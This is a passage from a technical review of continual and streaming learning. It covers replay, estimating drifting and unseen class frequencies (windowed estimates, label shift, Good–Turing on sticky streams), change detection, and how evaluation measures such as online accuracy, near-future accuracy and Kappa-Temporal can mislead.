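The questions follow the four-option format of MMLU, a standard test, so guessing would give 25%. The smaller model scored only 11.7%, so it may have partly lost the ability to answer in the expected form, not just the facts.

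A learner can also adjust the share of old text during training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare the model's current loss on each old text with its loss before the update. The method fills each batch by choosing between the old texts with the largest increases and new texts that the model still has to learn. Replay starts at zero and grows as forgetting appears. When a 12-billion-parameter model learned German, old text made up 24% of the training data. For legal text, the model learned the new material as well as it did with a fixed 10% share, and its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. These tests covered changes of language and subject, not date, and the method needs access to old text or a good substitute for it.

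*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) used no stored text. A model with 2 million parameters learned four simple tasks on three-digit numbers, such as addition and sorting, one after another. While learning each new task, it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, which eliminated forgetting. The model's parameters alone stored enough about the earlier data for these tasks, whose examples all follow a short rule. Facts that appear only once or twice in the training text would be harder to preserve this way, since a model is unlikely to generate them often.

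## Estimating class frequencies and unseen classes from a stream

A learner can track the exact cumulative class mix by keeping one counter per label. But the class probabilities may have changed since the early counts, the data seen in use may be unlabeled, and the counters hold no information about classes that have not appeared. The learner therefore has to estimate the current probabilities, the class mix of unlabeled data, and the unseen classes from a finite sequence. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the order of the data as well as the amount.

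### Choosing a window

When class probabilities drift slowly, a learner can estimate the current ones by counting labels in a window of the last r items. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one includes items from an outdated distribution. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) analyses this trade-off for independent items. It measures error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of class shares. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two distributions have no class in common.

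If class k has average probability πₖ within the window, the standard error of its counted share is at most √(πₖ/r). The sum of √πₖ over K classes is at most √K, so the sampling noise contributes at most ½√(K/r) to the expected error. The average distribution within the window also differs from the current one, by at most Δᵣ, the largest distance between the current distribution and any other in the window. Together,

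expected error ≤ ½√(K/r) + Δᵣ.

If the distribution moves by at most Δ per item, Δᵣ is at most (r − 1)Δ, and the bound is smallest at r = (K/16Δ²)^(1/3). With ten classes and Δ = 0.0001, the best window has about 400 items and the bound is 0.12. If the drift is ten times slower, the best window grows to about 1,840 items, but the bound only falls to 0.055. A longer stream doesn't reduce the bound, because the additional items are too old to help. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

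A learner usually doesn't know Δ, and it can't measure the drift directly from one item per moment. Mazzetto's algorithm therefore tries windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more items, and stops when a longer window gives shares that differ from a shorter window's by more than sampling noise would explain. It estimates the noise from the data and needs no prior knowledge of the number of classes, so it also works when new classes appear. (The single-batch window in logit adjustment had a different purpose, which was to match the correction to the current batch.)

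### Effective sample size

Neighbouring labels in a stream often repeat each other, and then r labels contain less information than r independent ones. The sticky stream shows how much less. Let Bₜ be 1 if item t belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The probability of no fresh draw in h steps is (1 − p)^h. Without a fresh draw the two labels are the same, and after one they are independent, so the correlation between Bₜ and Bₜ₊ₕ is exactly (1 − p)^h. The standard formula for the variance of an average, which *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) writes out for Markov chains, then gives the variance of the counted share over n labels:

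(πₖ(1 − πₖ)/n) · [1 + 2 Σₕ (1 − h/n)(1 − p)^h], with h running from 1 to n − 1.

For independent labels the bracket is 1. For a long sticky stream it approaches

A = 1 + 2(1 − p)/p = (2 − p)/p.

*Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) calls A the integrated autocorrelation time and n/A the effective sample size. With p = 0.01, A is 1.99/0.01 = 199, so 5,000 labels give about as precise an estimate of a class share as 5,000/199 ≈ 25 independent labels. For a class with a true share of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.06, compared with 0.004 for 5,000 independent labels.

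The 5,000 labels contain about 50 fresh draws, twice the effective sample size. The effective sample size is smaller because run lengths vary randomly and a few long runs dominate the count. A learner that accounted for the stickiness of the stream could estimate the class frequencies more accurately by counting each run once and correcting for neighbouring runs of the same class, which look like a single run.

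Rare classes are affected most. A class with a long-run share of 1% is absent from the 5,000 labels about 60% of the time, which would practically never happen if the labels were independent.

Dependence also changes the best window. Mazzetto's proof doesn't cover dependent samples, but replacing r by r/A in the noise term makes both the best window and the error bound larger by a factor of A^(1/3), or about 5.8 here. In the example with ten classes and Δ = 0.0001, the bound rises from 0.12 to about 0.7, which is almost useless because the error can't exceed 1.

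The labels alone also don't determine whether the class distribution is changing. The sticky stream can equally be described as independent draws from a distribution that puts all its probability on one class and occasionally jumps to another. The long-run frequencies stay the same in the first description, while the current frequencies change with almost every fresh draw in the second. An algorithm that assumes independence would treat a long run of 3s as drift and estimate the current share of 3s at close to 100%. This estimate is good for predicting the next label but poor as a measure of the long-run frequencies.

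### Class shares without labels

A deployed classifier often receives inputs without labels, but its predictions still contain information about the class shares if someone has measured how often it makes each kind of error. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia model that flags 0.1% of patients in autumn and 5% in January. The 5% includes false alarms and omits missed cases, so it is not the true rate.

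Suppose a classifier detects 90% of patients with a disease and correctly clears 80% of those without it, so it wrongly flags the other 20%. If a share s of the patients has the disease, the share it flags is

0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.7s.

If it flags 41% of the patients, then s = (0.41 − 0.20)/0.7 = 0.30.

With more classes, the same calculation requires inverting a matrix. Each entry Cᵢⱼ of the confusion matrix C is the probability of predicting class i when the true class is j. The predicted shares are C times the true shares, so multiplying the predicted shares by C⁻¹ recovers the true ones. Epidemiologists used this idea in 1966. Lipton and colleagues independently rediscovered it and added error bounds and a test that compares predictions on old and new data to detect whether the shares have changed.

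The method needs three conditions. The distribution within each class, p(x|y), must stay the same, because otherwise the error rates in C change. Every class in the new data must have appeared in the labelled data. C must also be invertible, which it isn't if the classifier can't distinguish two classes at all.

The method can work with a biased or inaccurate classifier, but poor accuracy magnifies the noise in the estimate. In the example, a sample of 1,000 patients gives the flagged share a standard error of 0.016, and dividing by 0.7 raises this to 0.022 for the true share. If the classifier were correct for only 55% of the patients in each class, the divisor would be 0.1 and the error about seven times larger. A change in p(x|y) causes an error that more data can't remove. If a new X-ray machine raised the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 0.25, a flagged share of 0.41 would correspond to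 a true share of about 0.25, but the old matrix would still give 0.30.

In continual learning, C also goes out of date with every update, because the classifier changes. Measuring it again requires labelled items that the model did not train on, since accuracy on replayed items is usually too high. A buffer with five items for each of 100 classes would be far too small, because each column of C would be estimated from only five predictions.

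Other methods handle class shares that keep changing. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) updates a probability distribution over the shares as unlabelled data arrive, and *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) aims to detect changes quickly. *Online Label Shift* (Baby, Garg and colleagues, 2023) and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) bound the learner's total loss relative to a comparator. All of these methods assume that p(x|y) stays fixed.

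### A class missing from the matrix

Suppose a new disease appears and accounts for 20% of the patients. The other patients keep their old proportions, so 24% of all patients have the known disease and 56% are healthy. The confusion matrix has no column for the new disease, so the estimate depends on how often the classifier flags those patients.

| New-disease patients flagged | All patients flagged | Estimated share of known disease | True share |
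|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50.8% | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 41% | 41.0% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 0% | 32.8% | 0.18 | 0.24 |

In the middle row, the total is the same as before the new disease appeared, so the disease cannot be detected from the predictions. A mixture of the two known classes always gives a flagged share between 20% and 90%, so only a share outside that range would rule out such a mixture.

Using the inputs themselves instead of the predictions doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that even unlimited unlabelled data don't determine the class shares. In any explanation of the data, one can multiply the shares of all known classes by a number ρ between 0 and 1 and assign the inputs this removes to the new class, without changing the overall distribution of inputs. For example, a population with 30% diseased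 and 70% healthy patients produces the same distribution of inputs as one with 15% diseased, 35% healthy and 50% from a new class whose members look like a 30/70 mixture of the other two.

Extra assumptions can rule out such alternatives. If 10% of patients with the known disease show a pattern that never occurs in anyone else, and 2.4% of all patients show it, then 24% of all patients have the disease, however many new classes there are. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (2022) proves that conditions of this kind, which require some separation between the new class and the known ones, are enough to identify every class's share. Liu and colleagues object that the conditions are hard to ensure in practice and fail for many common distributions. Normal distributions, for example, overlap everywhere.

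Their own method allows overlap. It assumes that the logarithm of the ratio between any two class densities is a linear function of chosen features, such as those of a pretrained network. This identifies the shares and gives confidence intervals for them, but the assumption must also hold for the new class, which has no labelled examples. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the separation conditions are not enough if the inputs within the known classes also change.

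### The probability of classes not yet seen

A learner can recognize a new class from its label when it arrives, but may need to know beforehand how likely unseen classes are. The missing mass is the total probability of the classes that have not yet appeared. If it is 0.2, an example drawn at random from the long-run class distribution has a 20% chance of belonging to a class the model has never trained on.

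The classic Good–Turing estimate is the number of classes seen exactly once, divided by the number of items n. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) traces it to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma code. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and later forgot Turing's simple argument for it.

A modern justification is to leave out each item in turn and check whether its class appears among the others. The answer is no exactly when the class appeared only once, so the fraction of "no" answers is the Good–Turing estimate. If the items are independent, the one left out is a fresh draw relative to the other n − 1. The estimate therefore has the same average as the missing mass after n − 1 items. This exceeds the average missing mass after n items by

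Σₖ πₖ²(1 − πₖ)^(n−1),

which is at most 1/n, because πₖ(1 − πₖ)^(n−1) never exceeds 1/n and the πₖ sum to 1.

With 100 independent draws from 100 equally likely classes, the missing mass (the total probability of the unseen classes) averages 0.366, and its estimate averages 0.370. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025), the estimate closely followed the true value in simulated draws from 100 equally likely symbols. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends the leave-one-out argument to many other quantities, including the probability of unseen items with a given property.

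The argument fails on sorted data. Suppose there are 100 equally likely classes and the stream has delivered 500 images from each of the first ten. None of these classes appeared only once, so the estimate is 0, but the missing mass is 0.9. In a shuffled stream, 5,000 images would almost certainly include all 100 classes, and an estimate of 0 would be correct. In the sorted stream, the image left out is not a fresh draw, because sorting grouped it with the 499 other images of its class.

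### Why Good–Turing fails on sticky streams

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) prove in *Just Wing It* that the estimator can fail on sticky streams of any length. Suppose there are K = 1.2n equally likely classes and p = 1/4.

An item can be the only one of its class only if its neighbour belongs to a different class, which happens with probability at most p. The average Good–Turing estimate is therefore at most 0.25. The stream contains about n/4 fresh draws, so on average it includes at most about n/4 classes. The average missing mass is then at least about 1 − 0.25/1.2 = 0.79.

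The average error is thus more than 1/2, however large n is. Since the error can't exceed 1, it must be at least 1/4 in at least a third of such streams. (Pananjady and colleagues derive a weaker figure, 1/16, which is enough for the proof.) So the estimator is inconsistent, meaning its error doesn't tend to zero as the data increase.

This result requires the number of classes to grow with the stream. If the number is fixed, every class eventually appears in a sticky stream, and both the estimate and the missing mass reach zero. But this can take a long time. With 100 equally likely classes and p = 0.01, the missing mass after 5,000 labels still averages 0.60, while the Good–Turing estimate averages less than 0.0001.

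### Leaving out a window

Pananjady and colleagues repair the estimator by leaving out each item's neighbours as well. For each item, they remove everything fewer than w positions away and check whether the item's class appears in what remains. The estimate is the fraction of items whose class does not appear. With w = 1, this is ordinary Good–Turing.

In the sequence A, A, A, B, B, A, C, C with w = 3, both Bs and both Cs count towards the estimate, because neither class has items three or more positions apart. None of the As counts, because each has another A at least three positions away. The windowed estimate is 4/8, whereas Good–Turing gives 0. The calculation needs only two passes through the labels, since the first and last positions of a class determine which of its items count.

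The window has to be long enough for the remaining items to be nearly independent of the one left out. The relevant scale is the mixing time T, the number of steps after which the distribution of the next class is within a total variation distance of 1/4 of the long-run mix, whatever the starting class. Pananjady and colleagues prove that with a window of about T·log(n/T), the mean squared error is at most a constant times

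(T/n) · log(n/T).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of classes, and it applies to any Markov chain with mixing time T, not only to sticky streams. An earlier lower bound shows that no estimator can beat a rate of T/n over all such chains, so only the logarithm could be improved.

In the stream with 100 classes and p = 0.01, T is 137 steps, and the theorem requires a window of at least 357. With 5,000 labels, w/n is then about 0.07. Even if the unknown constant were 1, the typical error could be as large as √(w/n), or about 0.27. The guarantee becomes useful only for much longer streams.

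The simulations used 1.2n equally likely classes. When each item repeated the last class with probability 0.5, Good–Turing's error stayed the same as n grew. A window of 4 was also too short, but the error began to fall with a window of 8. Windows that were too long did little harm, even for independent data, where a window of 1 is best. The best windows were 4, 16 and 64 for repeat probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

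A learner that doesn't know T can choose the window from the data. Pananjady and colleagues measure how many items in the last third of the sequence belong to classes absent from the first third. They choose the shortest window whose estimate, computed from the first third alone, roughly matches that measurement. The method has no proof. It worked well on mildly sticky streams but needed much longer sequences when the repeat probability was 0.9.

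They also tested the estimator on *A Tale of Two Cities*, treating each of its 10,542 different words as a class. The missing mass fell from about 0.45 after 600 words to about 0.1 after 19,200, and all the window sizes they tried gave similar errors. The same word rarely appears twice in a row, so this text is a much easier case than a stream of images sorted by class.

The same method estimates the total probability of classes that have appeared at most m times, with an error bound that is m + 1 times larger. This total may be more useful than the missing mass alone when evaluating a classifier, because a classifier usually can't recognise a class from one or two examples.

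### Tasks that never return

No window size helps if each class arrives in a single block and never comes back. In the sorted stream with 500 images from each of ten classes, the windowed estimate is 0 for any window up to 250, then rises linearly to 1 at a window of 500. A window of 475 gives the correct answer, 0.9, but it would also give 0.9 if no other classes existed.

Any estimator would have this problem. Suppose 5,000 images have shown ten classes. The missing mass is 0 if no other classes exist, but 0.9 if there are 100 equally likely classes. The same 5,000 images can occur in both cases, so any estimator must give the same answer in both, and in one of them the error is at least 0.45. The theorem for the windowed estimator excludes this situation by assuming that the stream mixes, so that classes eventually return at their long-run frequencies. Split MNIST and most other class-incremental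 benchmarks violate this assumption.

If whole tasks return at random, the learner can apply Good–Turing to tasks instead of images. Suppose each task is an independent draw from a fixed collection, and 5 of the first 20 draws were tasks that appeared only once. The estimated probability that the next task is new is 5/20. The sample size is 20 regardless of how many images each task contains, and the learner needs to know where tasks begin and end.

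### Detecting changes

In a task-free stream, the learner has to find these boundaries itself. *LargeMonitor* passes each batch through a frozen pretrained network and compares the batch's features with those of recent items. It adds up the drops in similarity below the recent norm and signals a change when the total passes a threshold, so a brief dip doesn't trigger an alarm. A second model, which handles both images and text, then compares images from before and after the change and classifies the cause as new classes, a new domain, corrupted images or a false alarm. Because the network is frozen, training the classifier doesn't alter the features and so can't be mistaken for a change in the data.

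*LargeMonitor* added the boundary alarms to an existing method, MVP-R, which then temporarily changed how many updates it made per batch. The table shows percent accuracy on Si-Blurry streams with 2,000 stored images.

| Dataset | Average over the stream, without alarms | With alarms | Final, without alarms | With alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 78.2 | 80.0 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 80.9 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |
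| ImageNet-R | 48.1 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 49.3 |

On the first two datasets, average accuracy rose but final accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the alarms mainly helped the model adapt sooner. Without stored images, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.7% to 63.1%.

Gradual changes were harder to detect. On CORe50, where the classes stay the same and the surroundings change, only the largest network, with 6.7 billion parameters, found every boundary without error. Smaller networks detected boundaries late or missed some.

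Even a perfect detector would not reveal the missing mass of the sorted stream. It would find the nine boundaries between the ten classes in the stream, but those boundaries would be the same whether 10 classes exist or 100. For unlabelled data, an alarm for a new class would show that the confusion matrix is incomplete, but filling in the missing column would still require labelled examples or one of the extra assumptions.

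An alarm can also do harm if the learner responds by discarding the statistics it has collected. Some streaming decision trees do this because their designers expected old data to become misleading after a change. *MIST* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested two such trees on streams with new classes. The detectors treated each new class as a passing shift and deleted statistics about earlier classes that were still correct. Turning off the resets raised the accuracy of one tree, HAT, from 17.0% to 32.4% on Split MNIST and from 25.0% to 61.4% on Pendigits, another collection of handwritten digits. The other tree, EFDT, improved only from 16.7% to 18.2% on Split MNIST and got worse on one of the six datasets. Pham and colleagues attribute EFDT's remaining errors to another loss of information, which occurs whenever the tree splits a group of items in two and the new groups start with no class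 statistics.

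## Testing on the next item when neighbouring labels are alike

Repeated labels make class frequencies hard to estimate, and they can also inflate a model's test score. Researchers often evaluate models on streams with test-then-train (prequential) evaluation, in which the model predicts each item's label before training on it. The online accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Neural networks usually predict and train on small batches instead of single items.

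This procedure needs no separate test set because the model predicts each item before training on it. If the evaluator averages the score over only recent items, such as the latest 1,000, a drop soon after a change in the stream shows how badly the change hurt the model. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) describes online accuracy as what an agent acting on the stream would have got right. According to Cossu and colleagues, online accuracy is the usual measure in stream mining, which focuses on adapting quickly to the current data, but is rare in continual learning, which usually tests on held-out data from each task.

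### Copying the last label

Consider a rule that ignores the input and always predicts the previous item's label. In the sticky stream, the last class is k with probability πₖ, and the next item repeats it with probability (1 − p) + pπₖ. The rule's expected online accuracy is therefore

Σₖ πₖ[(1 − p) + pπₖ] = (1 − p) + p Σₖ πₖ².

With p = 0.2 and 100 equally frequent classes, the squared class frequencies sum to 0.01, so copying the previous label gives an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 80.2%.

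A fixed image classifier that is right about 75% of the images in every class also has an online accuracy of 75% on average, whatever the order of the labels, because the images within a class are independent draws. On this stream, it scores lower than copying the previous label, which uses no images. Shuffling the stream would leave the classifier's score at 75% but reduce the score from copying to 1%.

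*Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) calls this rule the no-change classifier and compares it to predicting that tomorrow's weather will match today's. The paper measures the rule's accuracy on four popular streams.

| Stream | Always the most common class | Copying the last label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity (price above or below its recent average) | 58% | 85% |
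| Airlines (flight delays) | 55% | 58% |
| KDD99 (network intrusions) | 60% | 99% |
| Ozone (days with high ozone) | 97% | 94% |

Copying the previous label is more accurate than always predicting the most common class whenever neighbouring labels match more often than that class occurs. Intrusions in KDD99 come in long bursts, so copying is almost perfect there. On the Ozone stream, where only 3% of days are high-ozone days, always predicting the most common class is better.

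Neighbouring labels are sometimes alike only because of how a dataset was ordered. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) found that copying the previous label scored 43% on the original Poker-hand dataset, as expected for independent items, but 75% on a version distributed with the stream-mining software MOA. The paper could not explain why the MOA version was ordered differently.

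### Landmarks and photo locations

*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in two large image streams. Continual Google Landmarks (CGLM) contains about 460,000 photographs of 10,788 landmarks, ordered to imitate uploads to Wikimedia Commons. CLOC contains 39 million photographs from Flickr, and the model must decide which of 713 regions each one comes from. Both streams follow real timestamps, so researchers had regarded them as more realistic than streams with artificial tasks.

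Hammoud and colleagues' "blind" classifier predicts the most common label among the last K items, without using the images. On CGLM it worked best with K = 1, which is the copying rule, and reached 50% accuracy. On CLOC it reached 17% with K = 10. They give the accuracy of random guessing as 0.01% on CGLM and 2% on CLOC. Choosing uniformly among CLOC's 713 regions would score only 0.14%, so the 2% presumably reflects the uneven sizes of the regions. Most of the repetition probably occurs because people often upload several photographs of the same place.

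They then built a baseline, OverAdapt, to exploit the similarity between neighbouring labels. It takes a neural network pretrained on Instagram images, freezes its features and trains only the last layer, always on the most recent items. With one update per incoming batch, it reached an online accuracy of 82% on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best earlier method they tested, and 27% on CLOC. To measure what the model retained, they tested it at the end of the stream on held-out images from the whole period, and it scored 5% on CGLM and 1% on CLOC.

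The table compares variants of OverAdapt, with results in percent. "Uniform" means each training batch is a random sample of all past items. The learner could store an unlimited number of these items.

| Training items | Trained part | Online, CGLM | Retained, CGLM | Online, CLOC | Retained, CLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | Last layer | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| Most recent | Whole network | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
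| Uniform | Whole network | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of training items. The first row uses Instagram pretraining and the second uses ImageNet, so the small gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the features.

OverAdapt doesn't receive the last label as an input, but training on recent items has a similar effect because it biases predictions toward recent labels. This bias lowers accuracy on a balanced test but raises online accuracy when the next label is likely to be a recent one.

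An earlier experiment shows the effect in much simpler models. In *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014) took a classifier that discards its old data whenever a detector signals a change, and replaced the detector with random alarms. On Electricity and on Covertype, a stream of forest types in neighbouring plots of land, more false alarms led to higher online accuracy. The same happened after they shuffled the items within each class, which removed any drift in p(x|y) but kept the order of the labels. When they shuffled the whole stream, false alarms lowered accuracy. A classifier that restarts often has learned little except the latest labels, so it behaves more and more like the copying rule. Higher online accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a change detector works.

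### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues proposed testing the model slightly further ahead in the stream. After training on item t, the model predicts the label of item t + 1 + S instead of item t + 1. Near-future accuracy is the fraction of these predictions that are correct. A shift of S = 0 gives ordinary online accuracy.

In the sticky stream, the S + 1 steps between the copied label and the tested one contain no fresh draw with probability (1 − p)^(S+1), so copying is right with probability

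(1 − p)^(S+1) + [1 − (1 − p)^(S+1)] Σₖ πₖ².

For p = 0.2 and 100 equal classes, this accuracy falls from 80.2% at S = 0 to 9.5% at S = 10 and 1.1% at S = 30. The image classifier's accuracy stays at 75% at every shift.

For real streams, Hammoud and colleagues use the smallest shift S at which the blind classifier does about as badly as random guessing. They avoid a larger shift because it would add more genuine change between the training and test data. This gave S = 256 for CGLM and S = 16,384 for CLOC.

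The ranking then reversed, with variants trained on uniform samples well ahead. They scored about the same as before, while those trained on recent items lost about 70 points on CGLM and at least 20 on CLOC. When Hammoud and colleagues allowed ten updates per batch on CGLM and five on CLOC, the best method was CosineFC, with 38% and 16%. It also had the highest retention on CGLM, at 77%. CosineFC combines uniform replay with a last layer that compares only the angles between features and class weights. Its inventors designed it for ordinary class-incremental learning, not fast adaptation.

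With one update per batch, simpler methods did best on CGLM. A nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features, which needs almost no training, reached 29%, and training only the last layer reached 21%. On CLOC, plain replay and CosineFC did best, at about 13%.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that adapting well and retaining the past go together, but a result in their appendix complicates this. On CGLM, batches made up of half recent and half uniformly sampled data matched fully uniform batches in near-future accuracy. On CLOC, the mixed batches clearly beat uniform ones in near-future accuracy but retained only about half as much. Some emphasis on recent data evidently helps for reasons other than repeated labels, such as real change in where people take photographs.

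They also acknowledge that they can't prove near-future accuracy measures rapid adaptation, and that the shift removes only correlations between labels. Neighbouring images may still share a camera, weather or viewpoint.

The measure also doesn't suit streams in which each class appears in a single block. In a shuffled Split MNIST task of about 12,000 images, copying is right half the time when the test item comes from the same task. Its overall accuracy falls to 10%, the level of random guessing over ten digits, only at a shift of about 9,600 images. At that shift, about four fifths of the test items come from the next task, whose digits the model has not yet trained on.

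### Scoring against no change

Stream mining had an older remedy, which keeps the next item as the test but compares the model with the copying rule. Žliobaitė and colleagues define the Kappa-Temporal statistic as

κ_T = (a − a_copy)/(1 − a_copy),

where a is the model's online accuracy and a_copy is that of copying the last label. A perfect model scores 1, copying scores 0, and anything worse is negative. In the sticky example, a model with 90% online accuracy scores (0.90 − 0.802)/0.198, or about 0.49, and the image classifier with 75% scores −0.26.

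Žliobaitė and colleagues collected 18 reported accuracies of adaptive classifiers on the Electricity stream, and only 6 exceeded the copying rule's 85.3%. The highest, 89.6%, came from a test on only part of the data.

Kappa-Temporal can be misleading when one class dominates. On the Ozone stream, always answering "no ozone" scores 97% and copying the previous label scores 94%, so the constant answer gets a respectable κ_T of 0.5. It gets 0 on Cohen's kappa, which compares the model's accuracy with that of a random classifier that predicts each class as often as the model does. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend the geometric mean of the two statistics, with negative values set to zero.

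Comparing OverAdapt with copying would not have shown its poor retention. Copying scores 50% on CGLM, so OverAdapt's 82% gives a κ_T of 0.64, while the network trained on uniform samples gets −0.32. On any one stream, κ_T increases linearly with online accuracy, so the two measures always rank methods in the same order, though κ_T can also show that a whole group of methods is worse than copying.

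The measures disagree because they answer different questions, as the sticky stream with p = 0.2 illustrates.

| Measure | Copying the last label | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Online accuracy | 80.2% | 75% |
| Kappa-Temporal | 0 | −0.26 |
| Near-future accuracy, S = 30 | 1.1% | 75% |

Online accuracy measures how often a system would be right if it received each label before the next item and the data kept the same order. Kappa-Temporal indicates whether the system is worth using under those conditions. Near-future accuracy measures how well the model does once the latest labels are no longer informative.

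### When the last label is useful evidence

Whether the label correlations are spurious, as Hammoud and colleagues call them, depends on the application. If someone uploads ten photographs and labels the first "Eiffel Tower", suggesting the same label for the second is sensible. A system that did not use this information would make more mistakes.

Žliobaitė and colleagues treat the last label as legitimate evidence and combine it with the input. If the input depends only on its own class, then

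P(yₜ = k | x, yₜ₋₁ = j) ∝ P(k|x) · P(k|j)/πₖ,

where P(k|j) is the probability that class k follows class j. This is the prior correction from earlier with a target mix that changes at every step. In the sticky example, the last class has a prior of 0.802 and every other class 0.002. The prediction should therefore differ from the last label only if the image is more than 401 times likelier under another class. If the probabilities are correct, this rule is at least as accurate as either copying or the image classifier.

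The other method adds recent labels to the input features. Both methods greatly improved ordinary stream classifiers on Electricity and Covertype, but the results were often only slightly better than copying the previous label.

A more recent experiment suggests that some models given past labels learn little beyond copying them. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Giannini, D'Andrea and Della Valle, 2026) tested a streaming random forest that received past labels as features, and the paper's own MAGIC Net, a recurrent network that used a sequence of recent inputs instead. All the streams have two classes. If the classes are equally frequent, copying the previous label gets a Cohen's kappa of twice its accuracy minus 1, which is shown in the third column below. The last two columns show the measured kappa over each period between changes, when the models were given the exact locations of the changes.

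| Stream | Label same as the last | Copying, if classes are equal | Forest with past labels | MAGIC Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 86.7% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Weather | 71.3% | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Air quality | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Power consumption | 51.3% | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.77 |

On the first three streams, the forest scored almost exactly what copying the last label would. The match is approximate because the classes were not perfectly balanced, but Giannini and colleagues also observe that the forest learned to copy on the synthetic stream and relied too heavily on past labels in the real ones. MAGIC Net did much better on the real streams, so the order of the data contained useful information beyond the last label.

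Copying also requires the last label to arrive in time. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that a bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent, and that a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. If every label arrives S items late, the newest label available for predicting item t + 1 + S is that of item t. Near-future accuracy tests this same situation, so its shift can represent a real delay. An engineer who knows the delay can set S to match it. Some correlation between labels may remain, but the deployed system could use that correlation too.

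### What recent benchmarks report

Neither remedy seems to have become standard in 2025 and 2026. The tools for the older one are easy to get, since MOA's *Temporal dependency in classification* lists both the no-change classifier and Kappa-Temporal among the software's features. *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (2026) still tests on Electricity but warns that repeating the last label scores well there. Giannini and colleagues report how often labels repeat, but they score their models with Cohen's kappa, which rewards a classifier for copying the previous label when labels repeat.

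At least one survey, *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), lists near-future accuracy among the measures for online learning. A more common response is to report online accuracy together with held-out tests. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* reports online accuracy along with the average and lowest accuracy on all classes seen so far, measured every 50 batches. Its own system had slightly higher online accuracy than DER++, at 97.7% against 97.0%, but DER++'s lowest accuracy was 6.5 points higher.

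Cossu and colleagues also recommend using both kinds of test. In their even-or-odd version of Split MNIST, a network without replay did slightly better than one with replay on the incoming images. On held-out images from all the tasks so far, the network without replay had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.46, compared with 0.94 for the one with replay. Held-out tests reveal this kind of forgetting without any shift, but they don't measure how quickly a model adapts.

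Late labels remain a problem for all measures computed along the stream. Scoring only the items whose labels have arrived can bias the result, so Prati and de Faria temporarily count each unlabelled item according to the model's class probabilities, then replace that estimate when the label arrives. The accuracy of this correction depends on the accuracy of those probabilities. On some of their real datasets, it recovered the correct value for the share of each class that the model identified, but only partly corrected the value for the share of positive predictions that were right.

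## How the test mix and the task boundaries change a score

Held-out tests avoid the problem of repeated labels, but the evaluator has to choose how much each class counts, where one task ends and the next begins, and when to run the test. These choices affect the score, and the stream doesn't determine them.

### The standard measures

Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on held-out data from task j after training on task i. With T tasks, final average accuracy is

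A = (1/T) Σⱼ a(T, j).

Average forgetting compares the final accuracy on each earlier task with the best accuracy the model ever had on it. *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026) uses the common formula

F = (1/(T − 1)) Σⱼ [maxᵢ a(i, j) − a(T, j)],

where j runs over the earlier tasks and i over all training stages before the last. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, start instead from the accuracy just after the model learned the task. Backward transfer is their difference with the sign reversed, so a positive value means that later training helped an earlier task.

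Accuracy over time includes the whole run. The version that Soutif-Cormerais, Carta and Van de Weijer (2023), in *Improving Online Continual Learning Performance and Stability with Temporal Ensembles*, call average anytime accuracy is

(1/t) Σₛ (1/kₛ) Σⱼ aₛ(j),

where aₛ(j) is the accuracy on task j after training step s, kₛ is the number of tasks so far and t is the number of steps. A cheaper version averages only the scores at the task ends. The table gives an invented example, in percent.

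| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – | 80 |
| Task 2 | 85 | 90 | – | 87.5 |
| Task 3 | 65 | 50 | 95 | 70 |

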